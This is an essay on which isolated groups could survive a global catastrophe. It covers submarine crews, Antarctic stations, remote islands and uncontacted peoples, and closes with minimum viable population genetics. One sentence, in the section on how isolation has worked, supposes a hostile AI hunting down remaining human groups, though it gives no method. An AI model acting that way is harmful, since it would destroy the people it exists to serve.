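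Old submarines are also less available than they look. The first Ohio-class boat is due to retire in 2027, but its replacements are late, and the Navy plans to extend the life of at least one old boat, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). A conversion would also need a dry dock, and the Navy expects 15 attack submarines to join the queue for one between 2026 and 2030 for decommissioning. Their crews will have to wait with them at the pier.

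That leaves the extra seeds, books, tools and training as the clearly cost-effective choice. They would not help a crew stay under water much longer, but they could help it a great deal once it landed.

### Who would be aboard?

Submarine crews are overwhelmingly male. The US Navy opened its submarines to women in 2010, and by 2016 it had selected 50 women to serve on Ohio-class boats. Because these boats have two crews each and spend much of their time in port, Turchin and Green concluded that too few of the women would be at sea at any moment to sustain a population. Some other countries have allowed women on submarines since the 1980s, as Beckstead notes, and more women have joined US crews since 2016, but men still far outnumber them.

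Having few women aboard would be a severe handicap, because the number of women limits how fast a small group can grow. If 10 of the 155 people on an Ohio-class boat were women and each had five children, the next generation would number 50. With 77 women, it would number 385. Turchin and Green think one crew could be enough to restart humanity, though an accident could easily wipe out such a small group. If most crews were half women and had some survival training, the world would have 20 to 60 usable refuges at very little extra cost. They also suggest carrying frozen sperm and eggs, but the crew would then need someone who could perform in vitro fertilisation.

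Crews could join together instead. If one submariner in 20 were a woman, an invented but plausible figure, 150 to 300 women would be under water at any moment. The crews would first have to find each other, and meeting could be dangerous. After a pandemic, a crew could catch the disease from survivors on land and then infect the next boat it met. A short quarantine would not reveal an infection that stayed hidden for years.

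Navies are good at choosing people who can live in a confined space for months, but those people serve in rotation and expect to go home. Nobody knows how a crew would behave after learning that almost everyone they loved was dead.

### Going ashore

Suppose an American missile submarine has 155 people aboard and 45 days' food when a strike kills almost everyone on land. Messages stop arriving, and the crew may need time to work out why, since a war or a broken radio could also cause the silence. The captain halves the rations, so they have 90 days to find somewhere to live.

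The crew need fresh water, soil that will grow crops, and a place free of contamination and infection. They also need sheltered deep water, because their submarine is too large to pull up to a beach. A remote island might suit them, if it isn't too cold for farming.

On a bare survival ration of 600 grams of dry grain a day each, the crew would eat about 34 tonnes a year. Inexperienced farmers with hand tools might harvest one tonne per hectare, then lose or set aside a quarter of it because of pests, damp and the need for next year's seed. The crew would therefore have to plant about 45 hectares, which would take around 4.5 tonnes of seed. A submarine on an ordinary patrol carries no seed or farm tools, and the Navy doesn't select its crews for their knowledge of farming. They would also have to fish, hunt and gather for the months it took the first crop to ripen.

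The crew might survive on food left in abandoned towns. Thirty-four tonnes is less than two large lorryloads, so if the strike had killed people but left buildings standing, one grain store could feed the crew for years. But if whatever killed everyone else was still in the air, water or dust, landing at a port for food might kill the crew too.

Turchin and Green propose protective suits, filters and radiation meters for the first trips ashore. They would also pack seeds, knives and other basic tools, fishing nets, hunting rifles, tents, radios, solar chargers and printed books on farming and technology. Most of this is ordinary equipment, and they estimate the additions would weigh several tonnes.

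The submarine would still be useful after the landing. Turchin and Green imagine it docked beside the first settlement, supplying electricity and offering shelter if conditions got worse. The settlers would need cables and transformers to use the power, and some of them would have to keep running the reactor even when everyone was needed in the fields. Eventually they would have to shut the reactor down safely.

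In their best case, the colony has several thousand people after a century, by which time most of the original equipment is gone, and a million after nearly 300 years. Growing from 155 people to a million in that time would require almost 3% growth a year, faster than the world's population grew even at its peak rate in the 1960s.

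## How isolated are polar stations, remote islands and uncontacted peoples?

A submarine crew has to come ashore within months. Some people on land go longer than that without a visitor, and a few communities have never relied on deliveries. How well isolation would protect them depends on how complete it is and on what they normally get from the outside world.

### Antarctic stations in winter

Roughly 1,000 people spend the winter in Antarctica, about a quarter as many as in summer. They look after the buildings and keep the experiments running. The United States has three year-round stations. The United States Antarctic Program's *2025-2026 Science Planning Summary* estimates winter populations of 188 at coastal McMurdo, 45 at the South Pole and 20 at Palmer.

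Summer flights to the South Pole started on 1 November 2025 and winter began there on 14 February 2026, so a winter crew can expect about eight and a half months alone. WIPAC's *Week 7 at the Pole*, a diary from the physicists who run a neutrino detector there, reports that the last flight of one summer left 43 people behind. The equivalent period at McMurdo is about five months.

Concordia, a French-Italian station 1,100 kilometres inland, has a winter crew of 12. The crew is completely isolated for nine months a year, according to ENEA, the Italian agency that manages the station's logistics. For four of those months the sun never rises, temperatures can fall to -80°C and no aircraft can get in, even in an emergency, according to *20 years in Antarctica* (2025) from the European Space Agency (ESA). ESA sends a doctor there every year because the crew's situation closely resembles that of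 astronauts. The isolation is only physical, since scientists in Europe stay in close touch with the doctor all winter.

Without fuel, a station would soon be too cold to live in. In January 2026 a tanker brought McMurdo about 20 million litres, mostly diesel, which was all the fuel the station needed for two years, according to *MSC Chartered Ship Completes Fuel Delivery for Operation Deep Freeze 2026* (Cannon, 2026). The margin used to be thinner. An older National Academies report cites an internal US National Science Foundation study, which found that even with much larger tanks and a bigger tanker, the US Antarctic programme would need three years to build up enough fuel to get through one missed delivery.

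Much of McMurdo's fuel is for the summer, when the station has more than 900 people and a busy airfield. The same stock could presumably last 188 people many years if they used it only to keep warm. The tanks at the South Pole hold more than 1.7 million litres, which The Antarctic Sun, the American programme's newspaper, calls more than enough for the winter.

Food would probably run out first. Crews at Australia's Antarctic stations grow a few vegetables indoors, such as lettuce and tomatoes, but the rest of their food arrives in the summer and has to last a year, according to the Australian Antarctic Division. Noel Tennant, who planned the orders, explained in the Division's *Feeding the troops* that he calculated what an average person would eat in a year, then rounded up in case the ship was late or bad weather stranded extra people.

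According to that article, Australia's four stations served about 152,000 meals a year and ordered 52 tonnes of frozen and chilled food for 2016–17. At four meals a day, the meals were enough for an average of 104 people, so the order came to about 1.4 kilograms per person per day, not counting flour, rice and other dry goods. Strict rationing might therefore make a year's food last two years. But a strike could come just before the supply ship, when the crew had little left except the margin.

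After that, people on the coast could try to live on seals and penguins, as some stranded explorers did in 1912. Concordia's crew would have nothing to hunt and no way to reach the sea.

Antarctica's isolation also depends on the season. In January, about 4,000 people are there, and planes and ships come and go. In July, there are only about 1,000, but almost nothing arrives from outside. The seven people on the International Space Station (Berger 2026, *Space Station returns to a full crew complement after a month*) are even harder to reach, but they depend on cargo from the ground and would eventually have to return to Earth.

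### Remote islands

Tristan da Cunha, a British territory in the South Atlantic, has a little over 200 people and no airstrip. Its nearest inhabited neighbour, St Helena, is about 2,400 kilometres away. Ships from Cape Town take about a week, and only a handful come each year. The islanders grow potatoes, keep cattle and sheep, and catch fish and lobster. They would probably not starve if the ships stopped, but they would run out of diesel, medicines and spare parts.

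The people of Tristan da Cunha would also have nobody to rescue them. When a volcano erupted beside their village in 1961, the entire population left by sea and spent about two years in England. If there had been no ships and nowhere to go, the eruption might have killed them all.

Turchin and Green describe an ideal refuge island in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*. It would lie several thousand kilometres from any large settlement, away from shipping routes and preferably out of reach of aircraft. It would have 100 to 1,000 permanent residents, fertile land, fresh water, a source of energy, a good harbour and a mountain high enough to offer safety from a tsunami. They think only a few of the world's million or so islands come close. They compare 15 candidates, surprisingly leaving out Tristan da Cunha.

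Their favourite is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with about 45 people at a scientific station. It has edible plants and animals, deep fjords for harbours, and mountains over 1,000 metres high. But it has no large trees, so survivors who had lost their ships might be unable to build new ones and could be stranded permanently.

| Island | Residents | Access | Food and energy |
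|---|---|---|---|
| Tristan da Cunha | just over 200 | by sea, about a week from Cape Town | potatoes, livestock and fish; imported diesel |
| Pitcairn | about 50 | by sea | may be able to support itself; an earlier population died out |
| Kerguelen | about 45 | by sea, 28 days for the return trip from Réunion | wild food, but the station relies on supplies |
| Easter Island | thousands | by sea and air | fed several thousand people for centuries before modern trade |
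| New Zealand | 5.3 million | many ports and airports | exports much of its food; imports all its refined fuel |

Turchin and Green sometimes overestimate how self-sufficient islands are. They count Spitsbergen, in the Norwegian Arctic, as self-sustaining and mention its coal, but its settlements import almost all their food, and Norway closed its last coal mine there in 2025. They also count Japan, which produces less than 40% of the calories its people eat. These islands could support some people without trade, but far fewer than live there now.

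New Zealand could feed its population, and it has the engineers, hospitals and universities that Tristan lacks. But it is not isolated on an ordinary day, because airliners arrive from several continents. Its distance from other countries becomes useful once the government closes the border, and a total simultaneous strike would give the government no chance to do that first.

### Uncontacted peoples

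At least 196 Indigenous peoples and groups avoid contact with outsiders, according to the latest count by the Indigenous rights campaign group Survival International (*Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples*, 2025). They live in ten countries in South America, Asia and the Pacific. More than 95% are in the Amazon, and Brazil has 124.

In 2000, Survival International knew of only about 70 uncontacted groups. Its count has since risen because government monitoring and Indigenous neighbours who patrol the forest have provided better evidence, not because the number of groups has suddenly grown. The organisation lists a group only if it has well-tested accounts from at least two sources or evidence that the relevant government has verified. Including less certain reports would bring the total to as many as 225.

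Survival International's count of 196 mixes peoples and groups because it follows each country's practice. Brazil counts each group separately, so the uncontacted Yanomami there count as eight. Peru counts the Mashco Piro as one people, although they live in several groups spread over a very large area. Survival International says that counting groups everywhere would give a higher total.

Nobody has a reliable count of uncontacted people. The largest group, the Mashco Piro, has about 750 members, and about 500 Hongana Manyawa live without contact in Indonesia. Some groups consist of a few survivors of massacres. If the groups averaged 50 people, the total would be about 10,000, and if they averaged 100, about 20,000. Both averages are guesses, but even the lower total is greater than the winter population of Antarctica and all submarine crews at sea combined.

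Peoples described as "uncontacted" know about the outside world and reject it, often because of what happened to their parents or grandparents. The word is disputed because it suggests they have never met an outsider or don't know that outsiders exist. Anthropologists in Peru introduced the phrase "peoples in voluntary isolation", which international law has adopted. Brazilian officials generally say "isolated", some activists prefer "free peoples", and some Brazilian anthropologists think "refugees in their own land" is more accurate. Survival International uses "uncontacted" but accepts that no term is perfect.

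Most uncontacted peoples have metal tools, which they have traded for, taken from nearby villages or found washed up on a shore. Some shout messages to their neighbours from a distance. In Peru, some Yine communities keep gardens at the edge of their villages so that the Mashco Piro can take food from them. The Hi-Merimã in Brazil seem to meet other uncontacted peoples regularly. A group that has no direct dealings with the national society around it can therefore still be only two or three encounters away from a city.

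People who write about extinction, including Beckstead, often mention uncontacted peoples as likely survivors. Turchin and Green suggest that the Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, might carry on unchanged if everyone else disappeared. That may well be true, but it does not give anyone else a claim on them. They have never agreed to serve as a safeguard against human extinction, and asking them would endanger their lives. They have a right to their land and to be left alone, whatever happens to the rest of the world.

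Uncontacted peoples are currently in far more danger from ordinary business than from any hypothetical strike. Survival International estimates that more than 90 of the groups could be wiped out within ten years if current threats continue. It found that logging threatens nearly 65% of the groups whose situation it could assess, and mining threatens more than 40%. Associated Press' *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025) also describes the pressure from roads and drug traffickers. Any estimate of how many uncontacted people would survive a future catastrophe assumes that these groups will still exist when it happens.

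### Supplies and immunity

An Antarctic crew is less vulnerable to common diseases than an uncontacted people, but more dependent on outside supplies. The crew members had the usual childhood infections around them as they grew up, and they were vaccinated and passed a medical examination before leaving home. They have a doctor, a warm building and perhaps a year's food, but they could not replace any of these. An uncontacted people can feed itself indefinitely by hunting, fishing and gathering, but has little or no immunity to diseases that most of the world regards as routine.

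Contact has been terrible for isolated peoples. Of the Indigenous peoples of the Brazilian Amazon who survived it, three-quarters lost more than 80% of their population. There were almost 7,000 Great Andamanese when the British colonised the Andaman Islands in the 1850s, and there are about 50 today. Violence caused some of these deaths, and measles, influenza and other infections caused a great many.

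Medical care has not always prevented deaths after contact. Sydney Possuelo, a Brazilian official, organised an expedition in 1981 to contact the Arara people and was determined that none of them would die. He took doctors, nurses, medicines and a helicopter, but Arara people still caught diseases and died. Brazil later adopted a policy of not making contact, which Possuelo supports.

Small islands can have a milder form of the same problem. In the 1960s, doctors on Tristan da Cunha noticed that colds broke out after a ship visited and then died out, because there were too few people to keep the viruses circulating. Although the islanders were healthier than most people between visits, they were more vulnerable when a ship came.

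How much uncontacted peoples' lack of immunity would matter in a global catastrophe depends on the cause. Nobody would be immune to a completely new disease, so they would lose much of their usual disadvantage and keep the benefit of distance. If the cause were something other than a disease, their lack of immunity would hardly matter at first, but it might later if survivors from elsewhere came into the forest looking for food or safety. Measles would probably die out in a small band of travellers, but tuberculosis can persist in one person for decades, so a few well-meaning refugees could destroy a community that had come through the catastrophe unharmed.

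### How isolation has worked in practice

In 1918, the two Samoas, neighbouring island groups with closely related populations, provided something close to an experiment. On 7 November, the steamship *Talune* arrived in Western Samoa from Auckland with influenza on board, and the authorities let its passengers land. About a fifth of the population died within a few months. In American Samoa, the governor, John Poyer, quarantined arriving ships, and islanders watched the beaches to turn back boats from the west. The territory recorded no influenza deaths during the pandemic. According to Turchin and Green, New Caledonia avoided influenza deaths in the same way.

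*Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions* (McLeod, Baker, Wilson and colleagues, 2008) compared death rates in 11 Pacific jurisdictions. The four that used strict quarantine to keep influenza out or delay it had lower death rates than the others. American Samoa and Western Samoa were equally remote, so remoteness cannot explain why American Samoa fared better. It was spared because its governor knew about the epidemic in time and acted.

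Islands did well again when COVID-19 appeared. Several Pacific countries closed their borders in early 2020, and some avoided an outbreak for around two years. Kiribati had its first outbreak in January 2022, soon after international flights resumed. Tonga's began the following month, while ships were bringing aid after a volcanic eruption and tsunami. The Marshall Islands had no outbreak until August 2022. Tokelau, three atolls with no airport, reported its first cases in December 2022, 33 months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

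By then most adults in these places had been able to get a vaccine, so delaying the virus protected them nearly as well as avoiding it altogether. That would not be true of every disease. Once the virus arrived, it spread fast, infecting thousands of people in the Marshall Islands within two weeks. A second disaster can also make isolation hard to maintain, as it did in Tonga, which had to choose between staying closed and accepting help.

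Places with land borders can also isolate themselves during a pandemic. Seth Baum and the geographer Vanessa Adams studied two of them, China and Western Australia. Between March 2020 and January 2022, China had an estimated 1,358 COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people, compared with 98,556 in the United States and 142,365 in India, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022). India's figure exceeds 100,000 because some people were infected more than once. Western Australia's official figure was 48.8, although official counts miss more infections than estimates do. Both places eventually reopened, and while closed they relied on governments that could enforce the rules and on continued trade with the rest of the world.

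Antarctica was the last continent COVID-19 reached. In December 2020, Chile reported 36 infections among soldiers and maintenance workers at its Bernardo O'Higgins base. Other countries had taken strict precautions that season. The Americans cancelled most of their research, quarantined travellers for weeks and converted part of the South Pole station into an isolation area, according to *2020...hindsight and the future*, an online history of the station. A year later, the virus infected about two-thirds of the staff at a Belgian station, although they were vaccinated and had been tested and quarantined on the way. Both outbreaks came in the southern summer, when people were arriving, and a crew already cut off for the winter would have been much safer.

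The Sentinelese have had no such outbreak that we know of, and they survived the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. It killed almost 230,000 people in 14 countries, and North Sentinel was one of the first places in its path. Two days later, an Indian Coast Guard helicopter crew flew over and saw no sign that the islanders had been harmed. A man on the beach aimed an arrow at the helicopter. Nobody could count the Sentinelese from the air before or after the tsunami, so some may have died without outsiders knowing. But the community clearly survived, without outside warnings or aid.

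Nobody was trying to reach everyone in any of these events. Influenza and COVID-19 travelled on ships and aircraft that were making the trip for other reasons, so stopping the traffic stopped the disease. The tsunami struck some coasts and missed others because of geography. A deliberate attacker might notice which places had escaped and try again, although Turchin and Green suggest that small, remote groups might not be worth a hostile AI's trouble at first. The record is therefore good evidence that isolation works against hazards nobody is directing, but it provides very little evidence of how often isolation would work against an enemy. Every success except North Sentinel's also depended on warning.

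### Which islands would do best?

Matt Boyd, an independent researcher, and Nick Wilson, a public health physician at the University of Otago in New Zealand, have tried to work out which islands would make the best refuges. They published their first ranking, *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020), shortly before COVID-19 appeared. They used published data to score 20 sovereign states, each with no land borders and more than 250,000 people, in nine areas related to location, population, resources and society.

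Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, with every other country well behind. The top three are rich and stable, and can produce plenty of their own food or energy. The order depends partly on how much weight each of the nine areas gets, and Boyd and Wilson say further research could improve the weighting. The gap between the top three and the rest is probably more reliable than the order within either group.

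The population threshold deliberately excludes Tristan da Cunha and almost every other island that is hard to reach. Global Voices' *Is the Caribbean apocalypse-proof?* (2020) reports that Wilson thinks smaller islands may well survive unaided, but the ranking is meant to find a "technologically-adept population" that could repopulate the Earth. A list based only on whether anyone would survive would be very different, with the smallest and least interesting islands near the top.

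Boyd and Wilson did not measure how quickly each country could close its borders once a threat appeared elsewhere, which turned out to matter a great deal within months. They also left open whether part of a country, such as Tasmania or New Zealand's South Island, might be a better refuge than the whole, and they thought somebody should ask the residents how they felt about being chosen. The University of Otago's announcement of the study proposed that New Zealand plan together with other promising islands, such as Australia.

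*Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021) used data from the first nine months of the COVID-19 pandemic to reassess the candidate islands. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland again looked the most promising. That is encouraging for the method, though nine months was too short to show how long a country could tolerate staying closed.

They then turned to nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail around the world. *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (2023) compares 38 island countries. It first assesses which of them could still grow enough food for their own people in a severe nuclear winter, then covers other things a society would need to keep functioning, including energy, manufacturing and political stability.

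Australia, New Zealand and Iceland did well again, and this time so did the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. The last two are much poorer and did not stand out in the pandemic ranking, but they are in the tropics, where some crops would survive a large fall in temperature, and many of their people already grow their own food. Australia has a very large food surplus, but its military alliance with the United States could make it a target.

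New Zealand's food supply has a wide margin. Wilson, Prickett and Boyd (2023), in *Food security during nuclear winter*, estimated that the country's main food exports contain 3.9 times as much energy as its population eats. In their worst case, production falls by 61%, which leaves

3.9 × (1 − 0.61) ≈ 1.5

times what people need, from the former exports alone. Most of this is dairy produce, so the diet would be monotonous, but nobody would have to go hungry for lack of calories.

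New Zealand would still have to get food from farms to towns. Tractors, milk tankers and processing plants need fuel and spare parts, and the country imports its refined fuel and many of the parts. Boyd and Wilson warn that without better preparation, failures in energy, transport and manufacturing could spread from one system to another and cause society to break down quite quickly, even with plenty of milk on the farms. A village in Vanuatu that grows its own root crops would have less to lose from such failures.

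## How few survivors could keep the species going?

Many of the groups most likely to survive a strike are small. An inland Antarctic crew may number 12 in winter, a submarine crew about 150 and an uncontacted community perhaps 50. Any of them could survive the strike and still die out a few generations later.

Conservation biologists, who face the same problem with rare animals, define a minimum viable population as the smallest group with a stated chance of lasting for a stated time. A group that will probably last a century can be far smaller than one that is almost certain to last a thousand years, so a minimum means little without both the chance and the time. Published figures for people range from about 100 to 44,000.

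### Chance in births and deaths

Good and bad luck mostly cancel out in a large population, but they may not in a small one. If a group has ten babies, the chance that two or fewer will be girls is about one in 18. If it has 100 babies, the chance that 20 or fewer will be girls is less than one in a billion.

A single accident can also do lasting damage. Tristan da Cunha had roughly 100 people in 1885, when 15 of its men rowed out to meet a passing ship and drowned, leaving only a few adult men. The community recovered, but it was not completely cut off. Two shipwrecked Italian sailors settled there in 1892, and some islanders still have their surnames.

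Even without accidents, births have to keep up with deaths. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, supposes that half of all babies are girls, 95% of girls survive to adulthood and 90% of those women have children. Each mother then needs an average of

1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 2.34

births to keep the population steady. If only 60% of girls reached adulthood, which is quite possible without modern medicine, the figure would be 3.7.

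The effects of a few bad years can take decades to appear. In another of Turyshev's examples, a settlement of 1,000 people has a quarter fewer births than usual for five years. Its population falls by only 1.7% at first. Twenty years later, a quarter fewer people reach adulthood each year, so births drop again.

A small group of founders is most likely to die out in the early generations. *Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) simulated a 6,300-year voyage to the nearest known planet outside the solar system. In ten sample voyages with 60 founders and a ban on any inbreeding, three crews died out, all within the first thousand years. The other seven grew to nearly 450, the most the ship's rules allowed, and then easily survived a disaster that killed 30% of them.

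Birth rates mattered more than crew size. When Marin and Beluffi limited women to an average of two children, a crew of 150 died out after about a tenth of the voyage, and even a crew of 14,000 died out by about year 1300 of the voyage. When women could have an average of three children while there was room, and could start having them at 32 instead of 35, a crew of 150 survived the whole voyage.

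### The loss of genetic variety

Members of a small group also become more closely related with each generation. Nearly everyone carries some gene variants that cause harm only when both copies of the gene are faulty. Relatives often carry the same variants, so their children are more likely to inherit two faulty copies. Biologists call the resulting loss of health and fertility inbreeding depression. A population with little genetic variety is also less able to adapt, for example to a new disease.

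The rate of loss follows from simple probability. Each person has two copies of most genes, so N people have 2N copies between them. If two copies in the next generation each come from a random one of these, the chance that both come from the same one is 1/(2N). A fraction 1/(2N) of the variety therefore disappears each generation, and the share left after t generations is

(1 − 1/(2N))^t.

"Variety" here means the chance that a person's two copies of a gene differ. Over ten generations, or about 250 to 300 years, the formula gives:

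- for N = 50, 0.99^10 ≈ 0.904, a loss of 9.6%
- for N = 500, 0.999^10 ≈ 0.990, a loss of 1.0%

The average person in the group of 50 would end up more inbred than a child of first cousins (6.25% on the same scale) but less inbred than a child of half-siblings (12.5%).

N in this formula is the effective population size, which is usually much smaller than the headcount. It is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one. In the idealised population, mating is random, the sexes are equal in number, family sizes vary only by chance and the total never changes. Real populations depart from all of these conditions. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, put the average effective size of wild species at 10–20% of the number of adults. People could raise that percentage by trying to keep their families similar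 in size.

An unequal number of men and women lowers the effective size in a predictable way:

effective size = 4 × men × women ÷ (men + women).

The effective population size is 100 for a group of 50 men and 50 women, but 36 for 90 men and 10 women, because every child must get half its genes from one of the ten women.

Growth limits the loss of genetic variety. If an effective population of 50 doubles every generation, it loses 1% of its variety in the first generation, 0.5% in the second and 0.25% in the third. The total loss never gets much above 2%, however long the growth continues. A group can therefore start very small without much genetic harm if it soon grows.

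### Why published minimums disagree

The best-known guideline is the 50/500 rule, which the geneticist Ian Franklin and the biologist Michael Soulé introduced in 1980. Under this rule, an effective size of 50 is enough to avoid serious inbreeding depression in the short term, which they took to be about five generations, and an effective size of 500 is enough to preserve a population's ability to evolve indefinitely. The first number came from the experience of animal breeders and limited data on domestic and laboratory animals. The second is an estimate of the size at which new mutations add genetic variation as fast as chance removes it.

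Frankham and colleagues want to double both numbers, to 100 and 1,000. They calculate that five generations at an effective size of 50 would reduce the survival and reproduction of a typical wild species by 26%, and they think conservationists should tolerate a reduction of no more than 10%. Other geneticists still defend the original rule. If effective size is 10–20% of the headcount, the revised thresholds correspond to about 500–1,000 and 5,000–10,000 adults.

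People may suffer less than wild animals from the same amount of inbreeding. Using historical records of human deaths, Turyshev estimates that inbreeding of 4.9%, almost exactly what five generations at 50 would produce, lowers survival by about 7% to 11%. The comparison is imperfect because this figure leaves out fertility and because survivors of a catastrophe would live in harsher conditions than most people do now.

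Natural selection can also remove harmful variants once inbreeding exposes them, a process called purging. *On the consequences of ignoring purging on genetic recommendations* (2015) criticises rules for minimum population size that ignore purging. The review *Characterizing and Eliminating the Inbreeding Load* concludes that purging should work in populations of a few tens or more, but less well in smaller ones. For people, purging would mean that some children died young and some adults could not have children.

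Surveys of animals and plants give higher figures. Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007), in *Minimum viable population size*, collected published estimates for 212 species and adjusted them to the same standard, a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations. The median was 4,169 individuals, or 3,876 for mammals. Forty human generations is about a thousand years, so this is a demanding standard. The equation that Traill and colleagues used for the adjustment shows how much it matters. Changing the standard to a 90% chance of lasting five generations would divide the median by

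(0.99 ÷ 0.90)^22.56 × (40 ÷ 5)^0.4365 ≈ 21,

which leaves about 200. That is only a rough guide, because the equation explains little of the variation between studies.

Flather, Hayward and colleagues (2011), in *Minimum viable populations*, found that neither data nor theory supported the general minimum of about 5,000 adults that some conservationists had drawn from such surveys. In reply, Brook, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Minimum viable population size: not magic, but necessary*, conceded that minimums vary widely between species and have no obvious threshold, but thought it unwise to ignore minimums altogether. For human survivors, the median is best read as a warning that populations of a few hundred often fail in the long run if they stay that size.

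Studies of space settlement deal directly with people, but they answer different questions. Marin and Beluffi ran 100 simulations for each starting number and found that 98 founders were enough for every crew to reach its destination without inbreeding. With 50 founders, about half the crews arrived. Many failures happened because the rules left nobody with a permitted partner, not because inbreeding made people ill. With 60 founders and moderate inbreeding allowed, crews arrived without trouble. The simulation assumed that the founders were all unrelated, about 20 years old and half of them women, and that the ship supplied whatever they needed. It also left out mutation and natural selection, so Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit.

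The anthropologist John Moore had earlier suggested 150–180 people for a 200-year voyage, while Cameron Smith proposed 14,000–44,000 for a voyage of five generations. Marin (2017), in *HERITAGE*, explains that Smith wanted healthy descendants even if a disaster struck on the way, and thought 150 people would be too close to extinction to risk it. Smith's figure is a safe number to send when planners can choose, which is very different from the smallest number that might survive.

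*Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) puts the minimum at 110 by comparing the hours of work needed to live on Mars with the hours that settlers have available. Larger groups need less work per person because they can share buildings and machines, and 110 is the smallest group with enough time for all the work. The calculation includes no genetics, and the result is close to 98 only by coincidence. Survivors on Earth would not have to make their own air, but they might have much worse tools.

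| Estimate | Minimum | What it counts | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/500 rule | 50; 500 | effective size | limited inbreeding for five generations; ability to evolve indefinitely |
| Frankham and colleagues | 100; 1,000 | effective size | the same, with stricter standards |
| Traill and colleagues | 4,169 (median) | individuals | 99% chance of lasting 40 generations |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | founders | every simulated crew lasts 6,300 years with no inbreeding |
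| Moore | 150–180 | founders | a 200-year voyage without too much inbreeding |
| Salotti | 110 | settlers | enough working time to live on Mars |
| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | founders | healthy descendants after five generations, even after a disaster |

Turyshev concludes that such studies do not establish a universal founding number. Limiting inbreeding to 5% over 40 generations takes an effective population size of about 390, and limiting it to 1% takes about 1,990, but neither limit separates populations that would survive from those that would die out.

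### What real founders managed

Matheny, whom Beckstead quotes, wrote that fewer than 100 founders originally populated the Americas and Polynesia. Judging by the genetic studies behind this claim, the founding groups were probably larger. Jody Hey's 2005 estimate for the first Americans, fewer than about 80, is an effective size, so the number of people who made the journey was probably several times larger. Nelson Fagundes and colleagues later put the effective size nearer 250. For Polynesia, Rosalind Murray-McIntosh and colleagues estimated in 1998 that about 70 women founded the Māori population of New Zealand, a figure that excludes men and children.

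Pitcairn began with fewer people. In 1790, nine mutineers from HMS *Bounty* settled there with six Polynesian men and about a dozen Polynesian women. Violence came much closer than inbreeding to ending the community. The men fought, partly over the women, and by the end of 1800 only one of the 15 was alive. But the women and more than 20 children survived, and by 1856 the community had 193 people.

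Tristan da Cunha's present population descends from about 15 early settlers. The islanders have an unusually high rate of asthma, which geneticists trace to a few of those founders, but the community has lasted for two centuries.

These cases show that a few dozen people can sometimes be enough, but not how often. Groups that died out left no descendants for geneticists to study, so the known founders all come from groups that survived. These founders also had advantages that survivors of a strike might lack. The first Americans and the Māori found plenty of game on land where nobody else lived, and they already knew how to live without industry.

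The evidence for a much older bottleneck is in doubt. In 2023, Wangjie Hu and colleagues reported in *Science* that the population of humanity's ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals some 930,000 years ago and stayed near that level for about 117,000 years. They inferred this from genetic variation among 3,154 living people. In the same issue, Nick Ashton and Chris Stringer pointed out that early humans seem to have lived in many places during that period, both inside and outside Africa. In 2025, Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song concluded that the bottleneck was probably a statistical artefact. Even if the bottleneck was real, 1,280 is an effective population size, so the total population would have been larger.

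Captive animals can recover from an even smaller start. Keepers founded a breeding programme for Cuvier's gazelle in 1975 with one male and three females, an effective size of three. According to *Analysing the pedigree to identify undesirable losses of genetic diversity*, careful pairing over the next 48 years mostly succeeded in preserving the population. But the keepers supplied food and chose every mate, and it would be wrong to manage a human community that way.

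### A crew, a station and a village

The table below gives the formulas' results for the groups from earlier sections. We assume that a third of the South Pole's winter crew are women, that a forest community of 50 includes 12 men and 12 women of childbearing age, and that the number of parents stays the same in every generation.

| Group | Headcount | Women who could have children | Effective size | Variety left after ten generations |
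|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile submarine, few women | 155 | 10 | 37 | 87% |
| The same submarine, half women | 155 | 77 | 155 | 97% |
| South Pole station in winter | 45 | 15 | 40 | 88% |
| Forest community | 50 | 12 | 24 | 81% |

The South Pole crew does slightly better than a submarine crew more than three times its size, because it has more women. These figures are optimistic because some people would have no children and others would have many.

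The submarine crew would also shrink long before inbreeding mattered. Even if nine of the ten women became mothers, each would need about 17 children to keep the settlement near 155 people, so its population would almost certainly fall sharply before it could grow. Large families would help, but the women might not want them, and nobody would have the right to insist, even to save the species. Pitcairn's history suggests that a group of 145 men and ten women could also turn violent.

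At the South Pole, food and age would matter more than genetics. The crew could not raise children on dwindling supplies and would have to reach somewhere with food. Even if they did, there might be no second generation if most of the 15 women were over 40. An all-male winter crew could not produce one at all.

The forest community has the smallest effective size in the table but probably the best prospects. It already has children, adults of different ages and experienced older people. It can feed itself, and its members know how to give birth and raise children without a hospital. It got through its founding generation long ago. The main genetic danger is that its members are already related, unlike a submarine crew drawn from all over the United States. A community that finds partners among its neighbours is in effect part of a larger population, but a few survivors of a massacre with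 no neighbours they trust may die out whatever happens elsewhere.

### Groups that never meet

If a strike left 5,000 people alive in 100 isolated groups of 50, each group would be a separate population. Even with an effective size of 50, which is a generous assumption, each would lose 9.6% of its genetic variety in ten generations, while a single population with an effective size of 5,000 would lose 0.1%. The groups might lose different variants, so humanity as a whole would keep more than any one group, but that would help only if people from different groups later had children together.

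Golden lion tamarins, small Brazilian monkeys that live in scattered patches of forest, illustrate the difference. *Estimating population sizes to evaluate progress in conservation* modelled seven populations of 142 to 1,303 animals each over 100 years. On their own, the smallest population kept 88.6% of its genetic diversity and the largest kept 98.7%. Managed as one population of 3,706, the monkeys kept 99.5%. None of the seven died out in the model, so the harm from separation over that period was a loss of genetic diversity.

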